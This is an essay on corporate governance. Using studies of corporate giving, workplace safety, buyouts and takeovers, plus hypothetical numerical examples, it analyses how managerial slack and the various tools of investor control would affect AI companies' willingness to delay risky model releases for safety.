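In *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013) tested whether managers spend shareholders' money on good works. They used scores from KLD, a ratings firm whose analysts recorded each company's strengths and concerns in community relations, diversity, treatment of employees, the environment and its products. A company's score was the number of strengths minus the number of concerns.

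In 2003 the United States cut the top tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15%. A manager in the top bracket could now keep 85 cents of each dollar that the company paid on her shares, where before she had kept 65 cents. Spending the company's money on a good cause therefore cost her more than it used to. Cheng and colleagues expressed the weight that a manager puts on payouts to shareholders as

ω = α(1 − τ)(1 + η)

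where α is her share of the stock, τ is the dividend tax rate and η measures how closely shareholders monitor her. At the median company the top five executives together owned 0.3% of the stock. Leaving monitoring aside, the tax cut raised ω for that stake from 0.195% to 0.255%.

The model predicts that managers with middling stakes in their company will react most to the tax cut. It barely affects a manager who owns almost none of the company. One with a large stake already has good reason to avoid unprofitable causes, so she has little spending on them to cut.

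The average score of the 503 large companies in the sample fell from 0.66 in the four years before the tax cut to 0.33 in the four years from 2003. It fell most in the middle third by executive ownership. By the end of 2004, scores in the middle third had dropped by 0.22 standard deviations more than in the highest third and 0.14 more than in the lowest. The gap with the lowest third was only weakly significant and faded by 2006, while the gap with the highest third grew to 0.29. The pattern did not appear when Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with invented tax cuts in earlier years.

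Cheng and colleagues also looked at shareholder proposals to strengthen investors' rights. Whether such a proposal gets 49% or 51% of the vote is largely a matter of luck, so companies just above and just below the line should be similar in other ways. The researchers had 3,853 votes from 1997 to 2011, of which 545 fell within five points of 50%. Where a proposal narrowly passed, the company's score grew by about 0.6 points less over the following year than where one narrowly failed, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Most of the close votes were held from 2008 to 2011, during and after the financial crisis, when managers may have been unusually responsive to shareholders.

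The two tests are fairly good evidence that tighter investor control reduces social spending at the margin. They support the premise that managers use part of their freedom on things that owners would not pay for. Cheng and colleagues intended this as a criticism and call the spending "unproductive", meaning unproductive for shareholders. In a 2023 revision, they reported that companies in the middle group also rose in value relative to the others after the tax cut. This result doesn't count against the argument for slack, which is about spending that lowers shareholders' returns. The argument depends on whether the spending helped anyone else, which neither test measures.

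Cheng and colleagues also found that a company's social score tended to rise when shareholders narrowly passed a proposal to limit executives' pay. Managers may have been taking part of their reward by supporting good causes instead, which would fit Elhauge's view that selfish and public-spirited spending compete for the same slack. But the estimate is too noisy to be strong evidence for this.

A founder with 5% of an AI company would be in the highest third by ownership, where executives typically owned about 2% and scores fell least after the tax cut. The model's explanation is that these managers had little unprofitable spending to cut. That would be discouraging for anyone who expects founders with large stakes to sacrifice profits for safety. But the explanation isn't entirely convincing, because companies in all three groups had similar scores before the tax cut.

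### Where the gifts went

Donations are easier to interpret than ratings because someone has to choose the recipient. In *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy*, Masulis and Reza (2015) studied Fortune 500 companies from 1997 to 2006. They found that companies gave more when their chief executive had personal charitable interests, and less when she owned more stock or the company had stronger governance. Companies that raised their dividends after the 2003 tax cut also tended to give less. As giving rose, investors valued the company's cash less, presumably because they expected to receive less of it. Masulis and Reza concluded that the donations served chief executives' interests and reduced the companies' value.

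Some gifts may also weaken oversight of managers. Cai, Xu and Yang (2016) found in *Paying by Donating* that companies made large donations to charities connected with their own independent directors. Most of these donations went undetected because companies did not have to disclose them formally, and the money may have made the directors less willing to challenge management. An AI company that paid for a safety institute run by one of its directors would raise the same concern, however good the institute's research was.

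Masulis and Reza (2022) later found that corporate giving discourages managers from raising outside money, especially debt, because outside financiers would monitor them. An AI company that needs investors' money for its next data center cannot avoid monitoring by not raising outside money.

Ferrell, Liang and Renneboog reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Socially Responsible Firms* (2016). They studied large companies in many countries and found better social ratings where managers had fewer chances to waste shareholders' money, for example where companies held less spare cash and tied executive pay to performance. Companies with better ratings also tended to have higher value. If good governance by itself produces responsible companies, the public has little to gain from slack.

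The two sets of findings may be compatible. Ferrell and colleagues compared companies' overall ratings, which cover a lot of conduct that pays for itself, and well-run companies probably do more of it. Cheng and colleagues measured how companies changed when managers' incentives or shareholders' power changed. A well-run company could have a high rating and still drop its least profitable good works after losing a shareholder vote. In that case, investor control would leave alone the safety measures that are compatible with profit and remove some of the restraint that sacrifices it. This reading is reasonable but unsettled, and Cheng and colleagues described the evidence as mixed in 2023.

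### From good works to catastrophe prevention

Slack could raise social spending without doing the public much good. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which KLD scores predicted companies' later environmental performance reasonably well, which is some evidence that the scores reflect real conduct. The scores can also change sharply with the person in charge. Apple scored between 4 and 6 in the early 1990s, then fell to 1 around the time Steve Jobs returned and ended its social responsibility programs. But the drop is very little help in judging whether Apple's computers had become more dangerous.

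Donations are even more doubtful. Fisch suggested that companies in heavily regulated industries might use them to lobby, which could explain why Exxon was a prominent donor to environmental causes. An AI company could fund safety research for the same reason. The research might be useful, but if the gift also helped the company persuade legislators to weaken a safety law, the public could easily lose more than it gained.

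Neither measure is a close substitute for catastrophe prevention. A company can raise its KLD score with a good volunteering program, and none of the five categories is designed to detect a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Cheng and colleagues examined donations by about 100 large companies a year, and the median company gave $30 million to $40 million. The delay in the AI example costs shareholders at least $1.5 billion, roughly 40 times as much. Executives also get more credit for donations than for preventing a disaster, because they usually cannot prove that the disaster would have happened. So a manager who gives generously to charity may still be unwilling to accept a long delay.

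A chief executive has a selfish reason to prevent an AI disaster that she doesn't have to maintain her company's donations, because the disaster might kill her. But this reason is probably weaker than it seems. If she owns 5% of the stock, ordering the delay costs her at least $75 million. Even if the disaster were certain to kill her, the delay would lower her own risk of death by only one in a thousand. To order it for that reason alone, she would have to value her life at at least $75 billion, so she would almost certainly need to care about other people as well.

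## How much caution slack can pay for

Even an executive who cares about other people can give away only so much of her shareholders' money. The six-month delay cost them at least $1.5 billion, or 0.3% of a $500 billion company, and many executives could probably get away with that. A costlier delay is a better test of the limits of slack and of what the public loses when investors tighten their control. All the numbers in the example below are hypothetical, though published models and one real company give a sense of scale for some of them.

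### What ten weeks are worth

A company worth $1 trillion has finished a new model. Each week it delays the release costs it $2 billion in value. Ten weeks of extra testing and repairs would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. The catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage and destroy the company.

The delay costs shareholders $20 billion. It also lowers their chance of losing the whole company, worth $1,000 billion, by 0.5 percentage points, which is worth $5 billion to them, so their net sacrifice is $15 billion. Society's expected damage falls by 0.5% of $100 trillion, or $500 billion, so each dollar that shareholders give up prevents about $33 of expected damage.

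For a delay of n weeks,

net cost to owners = n(k − qV)

benefit to society = nqD

where k is the weekly cost of delay, q is the cut in risk from each week, V is the value of the company and D is the damage from the catastrophe. Here q is 0.05 percentage points, so each week costs owners $1.5 billion and is worth $50 billion to society.

A weekly cost of $2 billion is plausible but far from certain. If investors require a return of 10% a year, postponing all of a $1,000 billion company's future profits by one week costs them about $1.9 billion. Losing ground to competitors could cost more. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) modeled three laboratories racing for a commercial prize that an early finisher is more likely to win. In the main scenario, each month of delay costs a laboratory about 2.75% of its expected payoff, which would be about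 $6.3 billion a week for the same $1,000 billion company. In a scenario where racing is less dangerous, it would be about $1.3 billion a week. Gan assumed that the laboratories put half their computing power into more capable models and calculated how strong the competition must be to explain that, so both figures rest on this assumption rather than on observed losses.

For comparison, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $0.6 billion a week, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its share listing that November valued it at around $1.5 trillion. Losing $2 billion a week would exceed its weekly revenue, so the loss would have to consist mainly of future business.

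The $100 trillion damage figure is modest for a catastrophe that kills people. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, so $100 trillion is equivalent to ten million deaths. Jones also estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of output a year on AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

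The $500 billion excludes what the public loses by waiting for a useful product. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers an extreme case of this loss. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might prevent most of those deaths. If the delayed model could do that from the day of its release, a ten-week wait would lead to about 12 million deaths. The catastrophe in this case would kill everyone, so cutting its probability by 0.5 percentage points would save about 40 million lives in expectation. The delay would still be worthwhile, unless it cut the risk by less than about 0.15 points. For a more ordinary model, the delay would be worthwhile unless the public lost more than $480 billion by waiting.

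### The smallest of three limits

Owners are not the only people who can stop an executive from giving up value. A court might find that she has gone too far, or the company might run out of money before anyone objects. A fuller definition of slack is therefore

S = min(L, T, F)

where L is the loss that courts would allow, T is the loss that owners would tolerate before they act, and F is the loss that the company could survive.

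The law probably sets the loosest limit. Elhauge cites examples from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law. The Institute considers it reasonable for managers to forgo 10% of profits by refusing a computer sale that would harm foreign policy, but not to give up more than 25% of profits indefinitely to keep a failing plant open. Elhauge's own 10% ceiling applies to cuts in existing profits. He doesn't think managers have to seize every opportunity that would raise profits by more than 10%, partly because courts would have no past profit figure to use as a baseline. Holding back an unreleased model looks more like passing up an opportunity than cutting existing profits.

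The dollar amount also depends on whether the 10% is a share of operating income or of company value. WGCU reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion. A tenth of that is $160 million, less than the hypothetical company loses in one day of delay, whereas a tenth of Anthropic's value at the offering would be about $150 billion. Since most of an AI company's value lies in profits it has not yet earned, the example sets L at 10% of company value, or $100 billion.

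The company's survival depends on its cash and commitments, which can run short even when its shares are valuable. Elhauge notes that a company with lower returns can still sell new shares at a lower price, borrow, or reinvest its earnings. Those options are harder to use for an AI company with small earnings and large computing bills. Time could also be the real constraint. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The lead between two American companies may be much shorter. The example sets F at $50 billion.

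Owners' tolerance is 3% of the company's value, so T is $30 billion. T is the smallest of the three, so S is also $30 billion. More lenient judges or a larger cash reserve would not give this executive more room, but more demanding shareholders would leave less.

A 3% loss would be hard to detect in the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, a fall of 13%. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), some prospective buyers had put the company's fair value as high as $2 trillion in early October, while some were considering $1.1 trillion after a market fall in November. Investors who disagree by that much will struggle to prove that an executive has wasted $15 billion. But they can see that a promised model is ten weeks late without looking at the share price, so they may tolerate less loss from a delay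 than from generous budgets spread across the company. The example doesn't account for this difference, because the executive in it can divide her slack as she likes.

### Three managers

Three managers with different priorities each run a copy of this company. Each has $30 billion of slack, spends $15 billion of it on the ten-week delay and takes the rest in private benefits, such as a prestigious acquisition that loses money.

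- The even splitter always divides her slack equally between restraint and private benefits.
- The manager who puts herself first takes up to $15 billion of private benefits and spends whatever is left on restraint.
- The manager who puts safety first pays for up to ten weeks of delay, then takes the rest for herself.

Now suppose investors gain more control and tolerate a smaller loss. Each week of delay still uses up $1.5 billion of slack.

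| Loss owners tolerate | Slack ($bn) | Even splitter | Herself first | Safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 2% | 20 | 6.7 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 1% | 10 | 3.3 weeks | 0 weeks | 6.7 weeks |

When tolerance falls from 3% to 1%, shareholders recover $20 billion at each of the three companies. The public loses about $170 billion of protection if the manager puts safety first, $330 billion if she splits evenly and $500 billion if she puts herself first. A smaller tightening, from 3% to 2%, doesn't reduce the public's protection under the safety-first manager, because she gives up $10 billion of private benefits and keeps the whole delay, which is the substitution Elhauge's argument relies on.

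Nobody could have predicted these results from the managers' earlier behavior, because they had delayed for the same ten weeks and taken the same private benefits. A company's record of restraint is therefore weak evidence of what will survive closer control by investors, which depends on what each manager gives up first.

Extra slack also affects the two managers differently. If owners tolerated a 4% loss, the manager who puts herself first would already have all the private benefits she wanted and would extend the delay to almost 17 weeks. The safety-first manager would stay at ten weeks and take another $10 billion for herself. So caution can depend more on slack when the manager has worse priorities.

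The table also assumes that every week of delay is equally useful. If the most serious flaws are found early, the public loses less from a shorter delay. Suppose the first five weeks provide 0.4 points of the risk reduction and the last five only 0.1. With $10 billion of slack, the even splitter can now afford 4.2 weeks, which provide about two-thirds of the full benefit instead of one-third. Gan's model has similar diminishing returns. When all three laboratories slow down together, the first 12 months of delay cut the chance of catastrophe by 28 points, from 75% to 47%, and the next 39 months cut it by another 41 points.

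But some safety work is useless until it is finished. If engineers need all ten weeks to repair the model, $10 billion of slack isn't enough for any of the three managers to pay for the repair, and even the one who puts safety first has no reason to pay for part of it.

### If the risk estimate is wrong

The 0.5-point risk reduction is the weakest number in the example. At 2 points, the delay would save shareholders as much as it cost them, so they would have no financial reason to object. At 0.02 points, it would prevent $20 billion of expected damage, which only equals its cost. Between these values, the public would want the delay but profit-minded shareholders would not. The upper value is a hundred times the lower one because the catastrophe would do damage equal to a hundred times the company's value. Changing the weekly cost would move both values but not their ratio.

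Uncertainty doesn't by itself change the calculation. If the delay has an even chance of cutting the risk by 1 point or by nothing, the average cut is still 0.5 points, so the delay is worth the same to a shareholder who cares only about average returns. Disagreement matters more, because shareholders judge the delay by their own estimate of the risk. If they think the work does nothing, they count the full $2 billion a week as a loss, and slack of $30 billion covers at most 15 weeks, compared with 20 if they accept the manager's estimate. If she can convince them that each week cuts the risk by 0.2 points, she doesn't need slack at all. Showing investors credible test results could therefore reduce the slack she needs.

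An honest manager may also be wrong about what the time will achieve. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. In a scenario built on the AI Futures Project's judgments, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the risk every 2.9 months. Ten weeks of that would remove about 42% of the risk, so cutting it by 0.5 percentage points requires a starting risk of about 1.2%. If the research is only half as productive, ten weeks remove about 0.28 percentage points, and shareholders' net sacrifice rises to $17.2 billion. If the engineers only wait for the launch date, the delay may not reduce the risk at all.

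### Who bears the loss

Shareholders gain only $5 billion from the lower risk because of limited liability. If the law could somehow make them pay for another $3 trillion of damage, the delay would be worth $20 billion to them and they would break even. Investors who own a slice of the whole market already bear some harm beyond the company. But the sacrifice would be larger than in the example if the company could survive the catastrophe because nobody traced the damage to its model. Shareholders would then gain nothing from preventing it, and the delay would cost them the full $20 billion.

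A more valuable company can't necessarily afford a longer delay. If its value and weekly cost of delay both double, its slack and net sacrifice also double, so the same 3% tolerance covers the same number of weeks.

### If rivals carry on

Rivals may release equally dangerous models while the company waits. Gan estimates how much this weakens one laboratory's restraint. In the main scenario, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that slows all three laboratories to the pace that is best for them jointly cuts that chance to 6%, but one laboratory adopting the same pace alone cuts it only to 57%. Across the degrees of slowing Gan tested, acting alone achieved 27% to 30% of what a common rule would. These results concern lasting reductions in research, so they are only a rough guide to a ten-week delay.

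Suppose the 0.5-point cut in risk depends on everyone waiting, and the company gets only 28% of it by waiting alone. The risk then falls by 0.14 points. Shareholders' net sacrifice rises from $15 billion to $18.6 billion, while the benefit to society falls from $500 billion to $140 billion. The public still gains, but each dollar of slack prevents about $7.50 of expected damage, down from $33.

Competitors might also react to one laboratory's restraint. In Gan's model, they slow down slightly if the commercial prize is large enough compared with what each laboratory is worth without it, and speed up if it isn't. The prize has to be more than three times that value with three laboratories and more than eight times with four, so competitors are more likely to speed up when there are four.

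A joint delay would be far cheaper for each company because none of them would lose its place. The only cost would be receiving profits later, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. For the $1,000 billion company, a ten-week delay would cost less than $6 billion. The lower risk is worth $5 billion to its shareholders, so their net sacrifice would be under $1 billion. A manager with only $10 billion of slack could easily afford that, if she were willing to spend any of it on safety.

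### What could be measured

Investors can observe a listed company's market value every day, although the figure depends on which shares are counted. The Paypers puts Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion at its first close, or $1.8 trillion including shares that employees and others may later receive. Accountants can use a company's cash, debts and purchase commitments to estimate how large a loss it could survive.

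The cost of a delay is harder to measure, but analysts could try to estimate it by comparing a company's sales and share price before and after it announced the delay. The share price would also react to whatever the announcement revealed about the model's flaws, and a 1.5% effect would be easy to miss in a volatile stock. Averaging over many delays would help, if companies gave honest reasons for them.

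Owners' tolerance for losses from caution can only be estimated within a range. If they accept a delay that cost 1% of the company's value, their limit was at least 1%, and if they remove the executive over a 4% loss, it was probably below 4%. The legal limit is even less clear because judges almost never rule on it. Testers can count the flaws they repair, but they have no reliable way to convert that count into a reduction in the probability of catastrophe. Gan's scenarios use probabilities of 75% and 25% for a race at full speed, while the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report medians of only 5% to 10% for the overall risk.

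A manager's priorities become visible only when her slack shrinks. Cheng and colleagues found that companies' social ratings dropped after shareholders narrowly won votes, which suggests that many managers don't protect good works first. But those ratings are weak evidence about catastrophe prevention. At an AI company, the most useful evidence would be internal budgets from a period when investors were demanding better results. They would show whether executives cut the testing team's computing time before or after they cut their own favorite projects.

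## What each tool of investor control would remove

To cut the loss they tolerate from 3% to 1%, for example, investors have to use particular tools, and each tool affects some decisions more than others. A bonus for launching on time affects the testing schedule every week, whereas a takeover threat matters only once a company has given up enough value to attract a bidder. In studies of mines, factories and nursing homes, closer attention to investors' returns made some places safer and others deadlier.

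### Stock and bonuses

Paying executives in stock makes caution more expensive for them. If an executive's stake in the $1 trillion company rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, her share of the $15 billion net cost of a ten-week delay rises from $15 million to $75 million. In principle, stock pay removes only restraint that sacrifices profit. But the share price reflects only what investors know, and they seldom see a testing team's results. An executive who can sell her shares in two years also gains little from preventing a disaster that would happen in five.

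Bonuses usually reward something narrower than the share price. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied an employee whose tasks compete for her attention and whose employer can measure some of them better than others. When a measured task pays more, she gives up more by spending an hour on anything else, so she spends less time on the tasks that nobody measures.

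Suppose the leader of a model-development team works 50 hours a week and divides them between preparing the release and searching for dangerous flaws. Her employer can see the release date but can't tell how thoroughly she has searched. An hour of release work is worth $100 to her in satisfaction. She cares about safety too, but each extra hour of searching is worth less to her than the one before, and hour number s is worth 200 − 5s dollars. If a bonus for an early launch adds b dollars to each hour of release work, she keeps searching until

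200 − 5s = 100 + b

which gives s = 20 − b/5.

| Bonus per hour of release work ($) | Hours on the release | Hours on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 25 | 35 | 15 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 |

The bonus doesn't change how much she cares about safety, and nobody tells her to neglect it. Suppose shareholders want her to search for 15 hours, because the flaws she finds in that time would otherwise drive customers away. A $25 bonus removes the five hours that benefit only the public, and a $50 bonus removes another five that shareholders needed. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a flat salary where important work is hard to measure, even if other work is easy to measure. Shareholders who understood this would limit release bonuses for their own sake, but they would have no reason to protect the five hours that benefit only the public.

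AI companies also pay researchers and suppliers in stock. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that this creates a stronger push for profit than ordinary shareholders could exert, because a company can't operate without its researchers or its computing supplier. Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back within days after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Three months later, employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter presents this account of motives as speculation, and the employees may simply have trusted Altman more than the board. But if managers use their freedom to please the people they see at work, as Bertrand and Mullainathan's results suggest, large stockholdings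 among those people are a reason to expect that freedom to produce less caution.

### Earnings forecasts

Stock analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' quarterly earnings, and investors can react badly to even a tiny miss. eBay's shares fell 22% after its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent a share below the forecast, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) recounts. A manager who is slightly behind the forecast near the end of a quarter therefore looks for spending she can cut or postpone without anyone noticing.

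Managers under pressure to meet earnings forecasts seem to look for savings in safety, among other places. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces with the earnings of the companies that owned them. The records covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Caskey and Ozel focused on companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, since many of these had probably strained to meet it. Injury rates at these companies were about 12% higher than at others. The median rate was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at other companies.

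Within this group, injuries were more common where companies had cut discretionary spending and where each worker produced more, which suggests less training and a faster pace. Struggling companies might have more injuries for other reasons, so the comparison alone isn't conclusive. But the link was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raise employers' insurance costs more, and at companies with large government contracts, which can lose bids over a poor safety record. Managers seem to have protected safety where neglecting it would soon have cost the company money.

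Shareholders probably lost from the neglect too. UCLA Anderson Review describes earlier research by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw in which companies' values fell as their injury rates rose. Pressure to meet earnings forecasts can therefore cut safety work that is compatible with profit as well as safety work that isn't. The three-week repair to the leaking coding assistant would be at risk if it pushed the launch past the end of a quarter, even though skipping it would cost more in the long run. A decision never to build a certain product would be less at risk, because analysts would not have included its sales in their forecasts.

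Analysts also ask questions, which may improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage, especially where internal governance was weak. Executives were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts were present. Analysts can ask an AI company about outages and data leaks, which customers notice, but they can hardly ask about a worrying test result that the company has never disclosed.

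### Coal mines with listed owners

A stock-market listing exposes a company to quarterly forecasts for the first time. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) studied American coal mines that passed from private to listed owners, either because the mine was sold or because its owner went public. They compared each mine before and after the change, which rules out many differences in geology and equipment. Their data covered 4,257 mines and 1,411 owners, and only 68 of the owners ever had listed shares. Federal inspectors visit underground mines at least four times a year and rate each violation by how likely it is to cause an accident.

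After a mine came under listed ownership, violations that inspectors rated unlikely to cause an accident rose 57%. Violations in the two categories rated more likely to cause one did not change significantly. The differences were largest where an accident would have been most severe. Mines averaged 0.022 deaths a year, and listed ownership added about 0.097, or roughly one extra death for every ten years a mine operated. Miners also produced 13% more coal per hour.

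This all happened while coal prices were falling. Shareholders can't easily tell whether poor results come from bad luck or bad management, so Gilje and Wittry suggest that managers under pressure raised output by taking risks they thought unlikely to materialize. An AI company's managers might do the same after a rival's successful launch, keeping the precautions against everyday failures but shortening the tests for disasters that will probably never happen.

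The coal study fits the argument about slack awkwardly, because listing opened a gap between owners and managers, yet safety got worse. Before listing, an owner who ran her own mining company paid for safety with her own money. She may have done so because she lived near the miners, since Gilje and Wittry found the change only at mines close to the company's headquarters. Her restraint was a personal choice, and it disappeared once the shares belonged to people who could observe the mine's output but not its risks. AI companies whose caution depends on a founder's wishes could lose it in the same way when they list, unless the founder keeps enough votes to maintain it. The size of the effect on deaths is uncertain, because deaths are rare and few of the owners were listed companies.

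### Amoral drift

A takeover can remove restraint that most shareholders want to keep. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) showed how this could happen even if every shareholder cared about the harm it prevents.

In their example, a clean company earns $100 and harms nobody. A dirty policy would earn it $150 and do $60 of damage to other people, so society is $10 better off if it stays clean. A shareholder who gives this damage a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, would vote for the clean policy if 100 is more than 150 − 60λ, that is, if λ exceeds 5/6. Suppose every shareholder's λ exceeds 5/6, and then a bidder who cares only about money arrives.

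1. The bidder offers $120 for the company and promises to buy whatever shares he gets. If he gets a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price of $110.
2. A shareholder considers what happens if the bid fails. The company stays clean and is worth $100, so she gains by selling at the $120 price and buying her shares back.
3. If the bid succeeds, she gets the $120 price by selling and only the $110 price by refusing.
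4. Her few shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for the damage. She sells, and everyone else reasons the same way.
5. The bidder switches the company to the dirty policy and makes a profit of $30.

Nobody has a matching reason to clean up a dirty company, because a buyer would have to pay $150 for it and cleaning it up would reduce its value to $100. Directors who want to keep their jobs may therefore adopt the dirty policy before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. They recommend letting shareholders vote on such policies, because a shareholder who votes knows that her choice matters only if it decides the result. The same investors can therefore produce one outcome through takeovers and the opposite outcome through votes.

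Amoral drift is weaker today than in the example. Hart and Zingales point out that Delaware law now makes the two-price offer very difficult and that poison pills effectively force a bidder to win a vote. They think the drift may survive mainly because directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximize the share price. But after the OpenAI crisis, the law professor Roberto Tallarita wrote that nobody had yet designed a watertight protection against it, according to Board Agenda.

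Takeovers are also too expensive to prevent small sacrifices. The ten-week delay costs shareholders 1.5% of the company's value, but a bidder would normally have to offer a much larger premium, and would also have to raise $1 trillion. A bidder might be interested if the company permanently refused to sell a product that would raise its value by 40%. The threat of a takeover would therefore endanger lasting commitments but not most delays, at least in a company where shareholders can sell control.

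### Activist investors

An activist investor buys a modest stake in a company and campaigns for changes, usually ones meant to raise the share price. Hedge funds run many of these campaigns. Such pressure for returns does not always make companies more harmful. Akey and Appel (2020), in *Environmental Externalities of Activism*, found that chemical emissions fell by 17% at the plants of targeted companies. Most of the drop seems to have come from lower production rather than from pollution controls, although emissions per unit also fell by 8%.

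Institutional Investor's *Are Hedge Funds Good at Being Green* describes a study by Yongqiang Chu and Daxuan Zhao, who found an even larger effect. Toxic emissions fell by more than 40% across targeted companies but by only 20% at individual plants. Chu and Zhao suggest that some companies closed or sold their dirtiest plants, which would explain the difference. A sold plant may keep polluting under its new owner, so the public's gain could be smaller than the fall in the company's emissions.

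These results make sense if activists mainly stop companies from doing too much. Baker (2021), in *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, found that targeted companies paid more to shareholders and cut investment and employment, but found no evidence that their operating performance improved. An activist who made an AI company cancel a data center and pay out the money would slow its next model, even if he didn't care about safety. But he would also have good reason to cut safety research that had no commercial use. And he would probably oppose delaying a finished model, because the company would already have spent the money to build it.

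Some investors want restraint for its own sake. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of their shares. They saw no sign that the funds had filed more shareholder proposals or cast more votes against directors, so managers may have been responding to what their owners wanted. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (2026) studied open campaigns by environmental activists. The targeted companies spent more on reducing pollution and their financial performance suffered, so these investors were demanding a sacrifice of profit. Large shareholders who feared an AI catastrophe could use the same tools to demand a longer delay than managers had planned.

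### A single demanding owner

A private equity firm typically buys a whole company, largely with borrowed money, and sells it some years later. Unlike a small shareholder, it has the power and a strong reason to watch managers closely. Studies have found that these buyouts made factories and other workplaces safer but nursing homes more dangerous.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared workplaces at 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007 with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. Injury rates fell by 11% to 15%, starting in the second year after the buyout and lasting through at least the fourth. Inspectors also found fewer violations, so the improvement was probably not just a change in reporting. Executives told the researchers that they collected more information and monitored operations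 more closely under their new owners. The fall was greater at companies that had attracted many analysts or short-term investors, a hint that escaping pressure for quarterly results helped.

The owners had a financial reason to care about injuries. Companies with larger drops in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell.

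In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes, 1,674 of which were bought by private equity firms between 2000 and 2017. They measured how many short-stay patients died during their stay or in the following 90 days. The homes admitted healthier patients after the buyouts, which hid some of the harm in a simple before-and-after comparison, where deaths rose by only 2%. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, so the researchers used distance to separate the effect of the owner from that of the patient's health. With this method, going to a private equity-owned home raised the chance of death by 11%.

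The homes cut the hours of nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, by 3%. They increased the number of registered nurses and seem to have maintained the quality of care for high-risk patients. The extra deaths were mainly among patients who were less ill, whose care depends more on the assistants.

Money explains much of the difference between the two studies. An injured worker costs her employer insurance premiums and fines. A nursing home receives about three-quarters of its revenue from the government, and patients and their families struggle to judge the quality of care, so poor care costs the owner less. Private equity owners seem to have reduced worker injuries but accepted more harm to patients, which cost them less. A similar owner of an AI company would probably guard customers' data and protect the model from theft, but would be less interested in work that mainly benefited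 strangers.

### Debt and computing contracts

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986), Michael Jensen, who helped develop the theory of agency costs, proposed using debt to keep managers from wasting free cash flow. Free cash flow is the cash left after a company has paid for every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want this money, but managers prefer to spend it on growth. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which kept spending heavily on exploration that earned less than it cost. Debt forces managers to pay out the cash because lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court if it misses a payment, whereas a manager who promises larger dividends can change her mind later.

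It also makes her cut small things that seem optional. Wardlaw described debt as a "hard claim" in Buyouts' *Take-privates may make companies safer* and said that companies short of cash tend to cut marginal spending such as workplace safety. His earlier research with Cohn found more injuries at companies under cash-flow pressure or with rising debt. Cohn and colleagues also found that injuries fell less after buyouts with more debt, though they had debt figures for only some of the companies. At the nursing homes, interest payments more than tripled after the buyouts, and quality declined mainly in homes with larger debts and other liabilities.

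Jensen thought debt was less useful for fast-growing companies with many good projects and no spare cash, because they have to keep asking investors for money anyway. That describes today's AI companies better than it does oil companies. But AI companies have other fixed commitments, including computing contracts they must pay for whether or not they have a new model to sell.

Suppose a company has $20 billion in cash. Each week its existing models bring in $1 billion, and it spends $1.4 billion on computing and $0.6 billion on staff and other costs. While it holds back its new model, it loses $1 billion a week, so it can wait 20 weeks. If it could cancel half of the computing, it would lose only $0.3 billion a week and could wait about 67 weeks. The contract lowers F, the loss the company can survive, unless investors will put in more cash.

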